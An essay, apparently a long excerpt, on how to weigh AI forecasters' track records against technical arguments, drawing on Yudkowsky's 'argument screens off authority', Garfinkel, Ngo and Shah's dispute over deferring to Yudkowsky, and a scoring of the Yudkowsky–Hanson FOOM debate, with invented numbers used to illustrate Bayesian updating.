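Caplan's method of betting against bold claims worked badly when he applied it to AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam within about three months. The method works when the people making such claims are usually wrong, but Caplan had no special knowledge of AI that could have helped him recognize an exception.

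Sceptics often predict only that something will not happen soon. In 2025 the writer Daniel Jeffries predicted that AI would not be "doing any job a human can do" within a year or two, according to the collection *2025 in AI predictions*. Hardly anyone would have bet against him if he meant that AI would not do all human jobs, but the prediction was much bolder if he meant that it would not do even one.

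Such forecasts usually build up a long run of small successes. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any year, and an enthusiast gives it 10 per cent. As with the Olympiad bet, the likelier outcome earns little credit, so each year without AGI gives the sceptic only about 0.14 bits. If AGI arrives, the enthusiast gains 3.3 bits, enough to cancel about 24 years without it. A sceptic who has been right for ten years in a row is ahead by about 1.4 bits, a useful lead but much smaller than a perfect ten-year record would suggest.

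## If you can check the details, does the forecaster's credibility still matter?

A reader of Bio Anchors who checked the source of its rate of algorithmic progress could see that the figure was weak, whatever she thought of Cotra's record as a forecaster. Yudkowsky made the general argument in 2007 with the slogan "argument screens off authority". One piece of evidence screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative. He claimed that someone who fully understands the argument for a claim learns very little more from the standing of the person who made it.

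### The geologist and the delinquent

Yudkowsky imagined a listener, Arthur, who hears two equally surprising statements about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90 per cent chance of being true and Charles's 10 per cent. He then hears two surprising statements about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Arthur again gives the first statement 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent.

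The two pairs differ once Arthur asks for the missing information. If Barry and Charles produce equally good technical cases and the references check out, Barry's fame gives him at most a small advantage. But David keeps a large advantage over Ernie even if they turn out to have the same credentials.

Yudkowsky explained the difference by the order of causes. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who see those arguments tend to believe it:

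truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

The expert's belief is a sign that a good argument exists, and a reader who has examined the argument no longer needs the sign:

P(claim | argument, expert) = P(claim | argument)

He compared this to a pavement beside a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While the sprinkler is on, the pavement has a 90 per cent chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance at 9 per cent. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90 per cent, and the fact that it is night no longer affects the estimate.

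In a companion essay, he applied the idea to the Wright brothers and the physicist Lord Kelvin, who doubted that heavier-than-air flight would work. On authority alone, Kelvin is more credible than two bicycle mechanics. But anyone who can follow the brothers' calculations, and asks to see Kelvin's, has much less reason to care who is more eminent. Once they have seen the plane fly, even the calculations hardly matter. In the same way, nobody needs forecaster A's opinion on whether a model passed a test once the results are public. But seeing one plane fly doesn't settle whether a larger one will. To judge that, people have to go back to the calculations, and perhaps to the credibility of the person who made them.

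### Before and after reading the argument

Suppose Ruth, who prefers to read the technical details, wants to know whether a new model's success in mathematics will carry over to software. She starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it will. Forecaster A says it will and has published an argument. To use invented numbers, suppose a strong argument would exist 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. A endorses 90 per cent of claims backed by a strong argument and 10 per cent of those that aren't.

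Before Ruth reads anything, A's endorsement is good evidence. A has a 74 per cent chance of endorsing the claim if it is true (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a 26 per cent chance if it is false (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, which raises Ruth's probability for the claim from 50 to 74 per cent.

She then reads the argument and finds it strong. The ratio for a strong argument is 4, which takes her to 80 per cent. If she had found it weak, she would have ended at 20 per cent. In either case, she would have reached the same figure without A's endorsement.

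This assumes that Ruth never misjudges an argument. Suppose instead that she mistakes strong arguments for weak ones, and weak for strong, at a known rate, and that her mistakes are unrelated to A's. Her probability for the claim is then:

| Ruth's error rate | Argument seems strong | Seems strong, and A endorses | Argument seems weak | Seems weak, but A endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
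| 5% | 77% | 80% | 23% | 39% |
| 10% | 74% | 79% | 26% | 50% |
| 20% | 68% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| 40% | 56% | 76% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 50% | 74% |

When Ruth and A agree, A's endorsement adds little if Ruth's error rate is low, and only 3 points if it is 5 per cent. When they disagree, A's endorsement should still move her by 16 points at that error rate, because one of them has made a mistake and it may well be her. If her error rate is 20 per cent, she should think the claim more likely true than false even though the argument looks bad to her.

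If Ruth and A tend to make the same mistakes, A's agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. They might both admire a fluent style, or share an assumption about how fast benchmark scores rise, as many participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament apparently did.

Ruth also has to know her error rate, and people are often bad at judging this. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of opponents of evolution who wrongly believe they know enough to assess the technical case. So even if Ruth prefers details to forecasters' track records, she needs a track record of her own. The best way for her to learn her error rate is to write down her verdicts on arguments and later compare them with what happened.

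### More information or better reasoning

In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished between two reasons for deferring to an expert. A "database expert" has more information than you do, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what the information means and may have no more of it than you. DeepMind's Hassabis was a database expert before the Lee Sedol match because he had inside knowledge of AlphaGo. Steinhardt was acting as an analyst expert when he saw, from two published models, that the Hypermind forecast for MMLU was too low.

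The two kinds call for different rules. With a database expert, you can adopt the expert's probability as it stands:

P(claim | the expert gives it probability x) = x

An analyst may lack something that you know, so you should adopt the probability that the analyst would give after learning your evidence:

P(claim | your evidence, and the expert would give the claim probability x on that evidence) = x

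For example, someone who had heard GPT-4's MMLU score before the public did had no reason to adopt the forecast of a brilliant analyst who hadn't heard it. It would have been more sensible to tell the analyst the score and ask for a new forecast.

Readers who have an expert's whole database and can interpret it need nothing more from its owner, but publishing the data does much less to replace an analyst. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out that a detective is more likely than a layperson to identify a murderer, even when both know all the same facts. Yudkowsky had accepted part of this in the essay itself, writing that judging a step in an argument may require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire, and that a good authority is also more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out.

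### Evidence the reader hasn't seen

Even a perfect judge of arguments can learn from forecaster A's endorsement if A has seen evidence that the judge hasn't. Suppose that Ruth has read A's published case for a claim about a model, judged it correctly and reached 80 per cent. She knows that A has also seen the result of a private test of the model, which had a 90 per cent chance of being good if the claim is true and 30 per cent if it is false. If A endorses the claim when the result is good and declines to when it is bad, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should move Ruth to 92 per cent. If A declines, she should fall to 36 per cent, even though she has found no flaw in the published case.

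Why details are missing also matters. Suppose a company runs three independent tests, and its model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each one if the claim is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. A pass on one test chosen at random would double the odds that the claim is true. But companies choose what to disclose, and a company that publishes any pass it gets will have one to show 99 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 78 per cent if it is false. That ratio is less than 1.3, so a reader who began at 50 per cent should rise only to 56. Now suppose an auditor sees all three results and endorses the claim only if the model passed every test. The auditor's endorsement would take the same reader to 89 per cent, which the reader couldn't reach by studying the published result more closely.

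Robin Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's essay that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience that can follow it, and that the arguments they do give are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that people still tend to trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the argument. Hanson saw no overall bias toward either authority or argument. Another commenter suggested that people appeal to whichever supports their side.

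### Is the asymmetry built in?

One commenter liked Yudkowsky's conclusion but found nothing in the argument to support it. The commenter wrote that one could rearrange some of the words and argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence.

This is half right. The asymmetry does follow from Yudkowsky's diagram, but the diagram is an assumption about how the expert came to believe the claim. In some cases the order is different:

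truth → expert's belief → quality of the argument

An engineer might watch a model solve hard problems in private, become convinced, and only then write a public case for its ability. The quality of her case depends on how convinced she was and how well she writes. A reader who already knew exactly what she believed would learn nothing more from it, so here authority screens off argument. Another commenter noticed that "argument" in the original diagram means both the reasoning that convinced the expert and the version she gives to others. Yudkowsky had tried to rule this out by supposing that David and Ernie each give the best explanation they can. That condition nearly holds for a mathematician who publishes a complete proof, but not for a forecaster who starts with a hunch and adds reasons afterwards.

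Screening off therefore has to be checked case by case. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, a paper by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, gives an example from American voting. Living in Massachusetts rather than Alabama was good evidence that a person had voted for Obama. But pro-choice voters supported him at about the same rate in both states, a little under two to one, so if you already knew a voter was pro-choice, learning their state added almost no evidence. Nobody could have known this without the polls. The equivalent test for forecasters would be to take claims whose arguments readers had rated equally strong and check whether those from people with better records came true more often.

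### When two readers of the same report disagree

After reading the argument, Ruth has the argument and her own verdict on it. Weatherson considers three ways to count them as evidence. They may be two separate pieces of evidence, the argument may make the verdict redundant, or the verdict may make the argument redundant. The third option reverses Yudkowsky's claim, with Ruth as the authority.

The choice matters when two equally able readers disagree. Suppose Ruth reads a technical report and says 80 per cent, while her colleague reads it and says 20. On what philosophers call the Equal Weight View, each should move halfway towards the other, to 50. In slides with the same title as the paper, Weatherson (2010) argued that this view is plausibly true if and only if judgements screen off evidence. If the report still counts separately, the two judgements might cancel out and leave whatever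 probability the report supports, which could be far from 50.

Thomas Kelly defended a position of that kind in 2010, arguing that what the two should believe depends on all their evidence, the report as well as the verdicts. If the report supports 80 per cent, they should both end up above the halfway point. He accepted that the opinions of many independent readers could outweigh the report. His view is hard to apply in practice because the colleague who misread the report is just as sure that it supports 20 per cent.

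The table of Ruth's error rates agrees with the Equal Weight View in one case, when her error rate is 10 per cent and she judges arguments as reliably as A. Her negative verdict alone would put her at 26 per cent, A's endorsement alone would put her at 74, and the two together put her at exactly 50. They agree here because the table assumes she learned nothing from the argument beyond her impression of it. But when both verdicts are favourable, each alone would put her at 74 per cent and together they put her at 79, so averaging is too cautious when two people reach the same view separately.

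Weatherson objects that letting judgements replace evidence could lead to a regress. If Ruth's verdict replaces the report, her verdict on that verdict should replace it too, with no obvious place to stop. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013), he adds that the Equal Weight View undermines itself, because not everyone believes it and its supporters would have to lower their own confidence in it. These are serious problems for a rule meant to cover every disagreement, but they matter less to a reader who has measured how often she and her colleague are wrong, since she can calculate the answer without a general rule.

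### Choosing an expert without judging the argument

A novice is close to the bottom row of the table, where it makes no difference whether the argument seems strong or weak. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: the arguments they make against each other, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

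Argument and authority are harder to separate when a reader uses an argument to judge the expert who makes it. Goldman calls a reader's justification direct when she accepts a conclusion because she has good grounds for its premises and can see that they support it. If she only notices which expert answers the objections, her justification is indirect. She still relies on the expert's credibility, because she is using the argument as evidence of it.

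C's agreement may be no evidence that A is right, even if C doesn't always repeat A's opinion. C might follow A only 40 per cent of the time, but be just as likely to do so when A is wrong as when A is right. C's agreement is evidence if C ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in A's reasoning and found none. Agreement from a few people who did such checks can be stronger evidence than agreement from a much larger group who didn't.

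Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't apply these tests reliably because doing so takes expertise. He shares Goldman's worry about trained debaters, and expects them to outshine any real expert who lacks their skill. Independence is also hard to judge, because scientists rely on one another constantly and how much of this is healthy differs between fields. An outsider who hears that a consensus is groupthink therefore has little way to check. Levy accepts that people use such tests and can gain knowledge from them, but he thinks the tests only extend trust from sources a person already relies on to new ones, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will extend that trust too.

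Levy's objection is strong against debate and agreement, but weaker against track records, because anyone can see whether a model passed a test by December. Goldman thinks a record can also help a novice judge people who don't have one, because experts with proven records can train others and vouch for them. His best examples are feats that nobody could achieve by luck, such as finding a series of steps to land a spacecraft on the moon. But most forecasts about AI are yes-or-no claims or benchmark scores that a lucky guesser can get right, and someone still has to decide which of them to count. Goldman also admits that people often can't get the records. A juror, for example, can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

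### Specialists, outsiders and novices

A forecaster's track record matters least to a specialist who has the full details. Yudkowsky said that he would always give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and there "algebra trumps authority". A specialist who agrees with the forecaster after checking everything can more or less ignore the forecaster's record on that claim. If she disagrees, she should find out whether the forecaster knows something she doesn't before trusting her own reading. The record also still helps in judging the forecaster's next forecast, which may come without an argument to check.

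Most people who follow AI closely are informed outsiders who can check only some steps of an argument. An outsider can find out who ran a test, which harness the testers used and whether a quoted training cost includes earlier experiments. She probably can't tell whether a new training method will keep working at ten times the scale. Details can make the forecaster's credibility irrelevant to the questions she can check, but to judge the training method she still needs to know how often the forecaster has been right about similar methods. On some subjects, she may do better not to check the evidence herself. Yudkowsky made an exception to his own advice for global warming, where he thought there were so many relevant observations that people who tried to check the evidence themselves would do worse than those who tried to decide which authority to trust.

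Even if a company publishes everything, the forecaster's credibility still matters almost as much to a novice, who can't tell a strong technical report from a weak one. The novice learns more from the forecaster's full list of past forecasts, especially on similar questions, and from asking whether the people who agree with the forecaster checked anything themselves.

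## Should a mixed record lower the weight of someone's views?

By June 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone on Earth. Many readers couldn't check his reasons and took his confidence as evidence. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that they were giving it too much weight, because he thought Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic, overconfident forecasts about technology. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at a few per cent. He still wanted people to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but thought they shouldn't defer to him more than to anyone else who was smart and had spent a long time thinking about AI risk.

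### Garfinkel's six examples

Two of the examples were plain failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute also worked on a new programming language, Flare, and claimed that people would use it to solve problems they could not realistically solve in other languages.

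The other four are more disputable. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with little computing power would find a few deep insights and build "a brain in a box in a basement" that could then improve itself. By the early 2010s he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 per cent. Garfinkel thought this was far too high because the arguments still had large gaps. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

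Nobody can check a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe against an outcome yet, so Garfinkel was judging the arguments behind it. A reader who finds those arguments stronger than he does will see less overconfidence. She has to evaluate Yudkowsky's reasoning herself before she can count such examples as part of his record, and people usually consult a track record because they can't do that.

Garfinkel said that his examples were cherry-picked and that a full review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. When Garfinkel shared the post on another forum, one LessWrong reader asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading.

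A list of failures can be almost worthless as evidence against a forecaster if a critic went looking for them. In an invented example, a good forecaster is badly wrong about 10 per cent of bold claims and a poor one about 40 per cent. If a critic draws two of someone's claims at random and both have failed, the odds that the person is the poor forecaster rise sixteenfold, because the probability of two failures is 0.16 for the poor forecaster and 0.01 for the good one. If the critic instead searches 30 claims for two failures, they will almost always find them for the poor forecaster, but also 82 per cent of the time for the good one, so finding them raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2.

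In reflections posted after the discussion, Garfinkel explained that he hadn't searched for failures in quite this way. From reading old papers and mailing lists, he had come to think that, at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, one dramatic belief about technology had guided his work. His examples were the guiding beliefs that came to mind. That would have been a better rule for choosing examples, since a guiding belief can turn out to be right, but Garfinkel realised he couldn't show that he had picked the main ones, so he dropped the claim. One commenter also pointed out that both clear failures came from the same, very early stage.

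### Is a mixed record the price of originality?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. Most people without such mistakes had made no big claims, often because they hadn't come up with the early insights themselves. Ngo would defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's. He thought deference on large questions is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He said the effective altruism movement had come to share many of Yudkowsky's concerns over the previous decade, and he considered this much stronger evidence than Garfinkel's examples.

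Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without their probabilities deserving unusual weight. The movement already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5 per cent or 99 per cent. He saw no reason why the person who first raised the alarm should be the best judge of that. He later added that people can be early because they are overconfident, as the excitable forecaster of AI breakthroughs was. Pioneers may also be attached to their theories. Former sceptics have at least shown that they can change their minds.

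Ngo is right that a forecaster who makes no bold claims has an empty record rather than a good one. He also warned that people can look well calibrated because they have already averaged in everyone else's opinions. Anyone who defers to them is partly deferring to the people they deferred to, and those who think for themselves in public lose influence. This is a reason to ask people what they would estimate before accounting for others' opinions, as well as for their final estimates, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk any more accurate.

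Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience and early insights. In a second version of the post, he would either defend his conclusion about deference or present the post only as some evidence of how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates were. He might also remove the example about coherence arguments, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of it. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic predictions and that people should publicly discuss influential thinkers' records.

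He also held that the good Yudkowsky had done was no reason to defer to him. He argued that Yudkowsky's beliefs would have been just as accurate if Yudkowsky had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. A commenter answered that the storm example left out Yudkowsky's decision to publish, which showed good judgement about what was important.

### A factor of two or a factor of thousands

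Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo's view suited people whose job is to find new ideas, but that probabilities matter for funders and people choosing careers, who have to act now. One of his examples was work to prevent a pandemic from causing human extinction. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. At that figure, the pandemic work would make a difference in only one possible future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent would think the work matters in half of them, and so would value it 5,000 times as highly. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95 per cent, which would reduce the difference to a factor of ten.

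Ngo answered with a calculation about another of Shah's examples, an organisation to help solve Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research were true. He supposed that Yudkowsky gave them a 90 per cent chance and that he himself gave them 10. Someone who had to defer entirely to one man or the other would face a ninefold difference. But Ngo proposed to halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, give the result 30 per cent of the weight and leave the other 70 per cent with his own view:

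0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

If Yudkowsky's views got no more weight than a typical AI safety researcher's, the figure would be about 0.1. Ngo assumed for simplicity that all the other researchers agreed with him. The dispute about deference therefore changed the organisation's estimated value by a factor of two, which Ngo considered small compared with the other uncertainties in making grants.

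The halving is a guess. It would be right if the claims that Yudkowsky called 90 per cent likely had come true 45 per cent of the time, but nobody in the discussion had a count of how often they did. Shah thought that many of Yudkowsky's probabilities were far more than double what they should have been.

Shah mainly objected that the calculation covered how likely the claims were to be true but not how much the organisation would achieve if they were. He compared it to judging a deworming charity against one that gives people cash. If one person thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the supporters of deworming are right and another thinks there is a 50 per cent chance, they could still disagree about the charity's value by more than a factor of 1.4. He guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project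 management, and that the rest of the field could lower it by no more than 0.01 percentage points. On those numbers, helping Yudkowsky would be worth a thousand times as much as funding everyone else. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

Shah is right that the calculation should include the size of the benefit, but then the person with the most extreme estimate decides the outcome almost regardless of their record. Suppose one adviser says a project is worth 1,000 times as much as the alternative, and all the others say the two are worth the same. If the first adviser gets 10 per cent of the weight, the average is about 101. Even if a terrible record cuts that weight to 1 per cent, the average is still about 11, and the money goes to the project.

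### Following advice instead of averaging beliefs

A month later, Richard Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) set out a general method for someone who has to choose between several worldviews and can't merge them into one. She should work out what to do according to each worldview and then combine those recommendations, rather than average people's estimates.

He gave the example of a student thinking of applying to MIT. One view is that she will probably get in and regret going, and the other is that she has almost no chance but would be happy there. With invented numbers, the first view might give her a 90 per cent chance of admission and a 10 per cent chance of being happy if she goes, and the second the reverse. Both imply a 9 per cent chance that she gets in and is happy, so on either view she should not put much effort into the application. If she averages the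 two views on each question separately, she gets 50 per cent for each and a 25 per cent chance of getting in and being happy, which is far more optimistic than either view.

Ngo suggested combining the recommendations by imagining a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate. Delegates get votes in proportion to how useful their advice seems, and spend them on the decisions they care about most. In the discussion with Shah, Ngo expected that Yudkowsky's delegate would not get to move all the money for biosecurity, but would get a share of the time spent teaching promising new researchers. Someone replying to the LessWrong version added that two researchers can hold opposite views on whether AI can be made safe and still recommend almost the same work.

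Under this method, overconfidence should reduce a person's influence less. Ngo argued that overconfidence often leaves people's advice unchanged because it doesn't affect how they rank the options. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90 per cent chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend working on its safety, and so will someone who gives it 50 per cent. This is true of choices within one field, but much less so when two causes compete for the same money. In Shah's pandemic example, the ranking may depend on whether the risk from AI is 50 per cent or 99.99 per cent.

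Ngo also thought that an accurate worldview could give bad advice. A person who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but one or two mistakes could do more harm than all the correct judgements did good. Caplan's bets against bold claims had the same weakness. Someone might also correctly predict that computing power would drive AI progress but believe that individuals can't affect the future, and would then have no useful advice.

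Shah agreed that the parliament was a reasonable model but disagreed that it made the weights unimportant. If Yudkowsky's share fell from 50 to 30 per cent, a fifth of all resources would move elsewhere. Ngo answered that AI safety already had more money than those in the field knew how to spend. Shah replied that people were a resource too, and that doubling the weight of Yudkowsky's worldview from 10 to 20 per cent could mean sending twice as many newcomers to study his approach. By then Ngo had raised his figure for that worldview from 10 per cent to 15 or 20.

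The weights still have to come from somewhere, and good advice is harder to recognise than a good forecast. A person may receive advice about a dozen careers and follow only one. Shah rated how easy each kind of evidence was to judge and how closely he thought it was related to an expert's future impact, both out of ten:

| Evidence | Ease of judging | Relation to future impact |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 |
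| Coherence of the person's worldview | 3 | 2 |
| Likely results of following their past advice | 1 | 7 |

Ngo rated the relation between coherence and impact a 5, because he thought the largest achievements often require a strong, consistent view. These ratings are intuitions, but they explain why both men still wanted to look at forecasts. Ngo accepted that people might have to use a forecasting record as a proxy for the quality of someone's advice, in which case they should give more credit for predictions that were original and right in direction than for precise calibration.

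In *Ingroup Deference*, a related discussion, one participant objected that acting on unlikely possibilities can be sensible, but that nobody should want to get the probabilities wrong. Ngo's method still needs good probabilities, since somebody has to decide how likely each worldview is to give good advice. Ngo admitted that delegates can bargain well only if they understand one another's views, and the method was meant for people who lack that understanding. He thought simple compromises would still work, because people find negotiation more intuitive than formulas for combining beliefs.

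### Scoring both sides of one debate

A year after Garfinkel's post, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tried to judge Yudkowsky's record without picking examples from a whole career. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023) uses a single PDF of more than 700 pages, which contains Yudkowsky and Hanson's 2008 debate, a second debate held in person in 2011, and further essays up to 2013. 1a3orn looked for predictions on which the two men disagreed and about which later events had provided strong evidence, then asked whether those events would have surprised Yudkowsky's readers or Hanson's readers more.

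| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
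| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Cyc is a large database of facts that people enter by hand so that a program can reason from them. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world, and Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011. Brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running the copy on a computer, looked as distant in 2023 as in 2008. But both men had been very unsure about dates, so 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky.

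On sharing between AIs, Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if two AIs learned about apples separately, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that most technologies begin with a wide variety of designs and later converge. By 2023 much of AI used one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. Developers could also adapt a language model to handle pictures, or merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers.

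Yudkowsky's view of compute held up worst. He had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. 1a3orn pointed out that the 2012 network AlexNet used existing methods. Its main advance was to run on graphics chips, which let its developers train a much larger network. AI developers then doubled the compute in their training runs about every six months until 2020.

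1a3orn found two other disputes too unclear to score. Yudkowsky had thought that a good design could do without most human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero supported him, as he said in 2017, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky also later recalled arguing in the debate that AI designs would work across many subjects, since humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the PDF for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument.

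1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though a reader could reasonably call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

### What readers disputed

The verdicts on sharing drew the strongest objections. One commenter said that exchanging knowledge between two language models was nearly impossible, and that developers usually trained new ones from scratch. Others cited research that had merged or connected models, but merging by averaging worked only if the models had started from the same early training. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had used "source code" to mean what an AI learns, not the general design its developers share. On that reading, a better transformer doesn't count against him, because one model's improved reasoning still doesn't transfer to another.

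The commenters also disagreed about compute. One asked whether today's chips or the paper that introduced the transformer would have helped researchers in 2008 more. 1a3orn would probably have chosen the paper too, but replied that almost nothing important had worked without a lot of compute. From 2012 to 2020, the compute in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold, compared with the 44-fold gain in efficiency that Hernandez and Brown measured. Much of the growth in compute came from developers spending more money, so algorithms may have improved faster than chips became cheaper, even though total compute grew far more than either.

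One reader rejected the basis of the scoring because he thought neural networks had brought no progress towards real general intelligence. He therefore gave Hanson the point on Cyc and Yudkowsky the point on compute. Few people would agree with him, but his answer shows that whoever keeps score needs a view about which advances in AI matter.

### What a fixed document can settle

Scoring one document makes it much harder to cherry-pick. Hanson and Yudkowsky face the same questions, their successes count along with their failures, and anyone can check what they wrote. Garfinkel's third example came from the same debate. He used it in his main text to show that Yudkowsky had underrated compute, but mentioned Hanson's praise for Cyc only in a footnote. 1a3orn's table includes both mistakes.

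The score still depends on how the grader counts overlapping predictions, as Kurzweil's did. The table gives Hanson three points and Yudkowsky two. But 1a3orn said the two questions about sharing mirrored each other, and counting them as one makes the score 2–2. If the critics are right about both questions, Yudkowsky wins 4–1. Another commenter grouped the predictions more broadly, crediting Yudkowsky with expecting AI soon and with very general designs, and Hanson with expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. Neither man attached probabilities to most of these claims, so nobody can calculate how many bits of evidence separate them.

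The comparison also doesn't directly test Garfinkel's conclusion. He wanted people to give Yudkowsky no more weight than other well-informed thinkers, and the debate compares him with only one of them. Garfinkel's readers wanted to know whether AI would kill them, but the scored questions are about how people would build it. Yudkowsky's mistake about compute is a good reason to doubt his idea that a small team could build AI in a basement, but his fear of AI doesn't depend on where someone builds it.

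## How can the two kinds of evidence be combined?

Ruth reads technical reports and Owen follows forecasters' records, so between them they should know more than either does alone. But if both update on the same result and then multiply their updates together, they may count that result twice.

### Counting a result once

Suppose someone thinks a theory of fast AI progress and a theory of slow progress are equally likely, and forecaster A endorses the fast theory. To use invented numbers, a skilled forecaster endorses the true theory 80 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 50 per cent of the time, and A is equally likely to be either. A would then endorse the fast theory 65 per cent of the time if it were true and 35 per cent if it were false, so A's endorsement alone raises the probability of the fast theory from 50 to 65 per cent.

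Forecaster A uses the fast theory to predict that a model will pass a new test by December, and the model passes. A pass had a 60 per cent chance under the fast theory and 30 per cent under the slow one, a ratio of 2. Ruth then learns from the technical report that the model made thousands of attempts at each problem. A pass with that many attempts had a 24 per cent chance under the fast theory and 20 per cent under the slow one, a ratio of 1.2. They should replace the 2 with 1.2 rather than multiply by both, because both ratios describe the same pass.

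| | Before the pass | After the news | After the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fast theory is true | 65% | 79% | 69% |
| Chance that A is skilled | 50% | 55% | 51% |

Owen objects that they have left out A's success. A relied on the fast theory and was right, so he wants to double the odds on the theory again. That would take them to 82 per cent, which is higher than when they thought the pass was impressive. But anyone who knew the theory could have worked out A's forecast from it. Once Ruth and Owen have asked how likely the pass was under each theory, A's forecast adds nothing:

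P(pass | theory, A's forecast) = P(pass | theory)

The pass does make A look slightly more skilled, because A endorsed a theory that has become more likely. Owen can't use that gain to support the theory, because it comes entirely from the theory becoming more likely. But he can give a little more weight to A's unresolved forecasts about other subjects.

A would have deserved more credit for adding something to the theory. If A had said 90 per cent when the theory implied 60, A would have scored 0.6 bits more than everyone who repeated the theory's figure. That would be a reason to prefer A's next forecast to theirs, even though they all hold the same theory.

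A's record from before the pass is separate evidence. If A's earlier forecasts on other questions had convinced Owen that A was 90 per cent likely to be skilled, A's endorsement would have moved him and Ruth to 77 per cent. The pass and its details would then have moved them to 80 per cent. They would have used both kinds of evidence without counting any event twice.

### Saying beforehand what a result would mean

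Like Brundage before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Epoch AI wrote down what different results would mean, in a guide published shortly before the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI warned that medals were an unreliable measure, because the threshold for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and because people and AI systems find different problems hard.

The guide used the previous year's results as its baseline. AlphaProof, Google's specialised system, had solved the hardest problem of 2024, but it did so with a long case-by-case proof that repeatedly applied the same given property. The author thought most mathematicians would consider this "grind it out" approach a dead end for interesting problems. AlphaProof had failed on the two problems that seemed to need more creativity. General-purpose language models could solve only two of the six problems in a similar American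 contest. The author therefore cared less about how many points a system scored than about whether it found a creative solution.

| Outcome | Meaning given in advance | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | Perhaps nothing new | 70% | Google announced no AlphaProof score |
| AlphaProof solves a problem creatively | New ground | 5% | No score |
| A language model solves three problems | Steady progress at writing proofs | 60% | Two models solved five |
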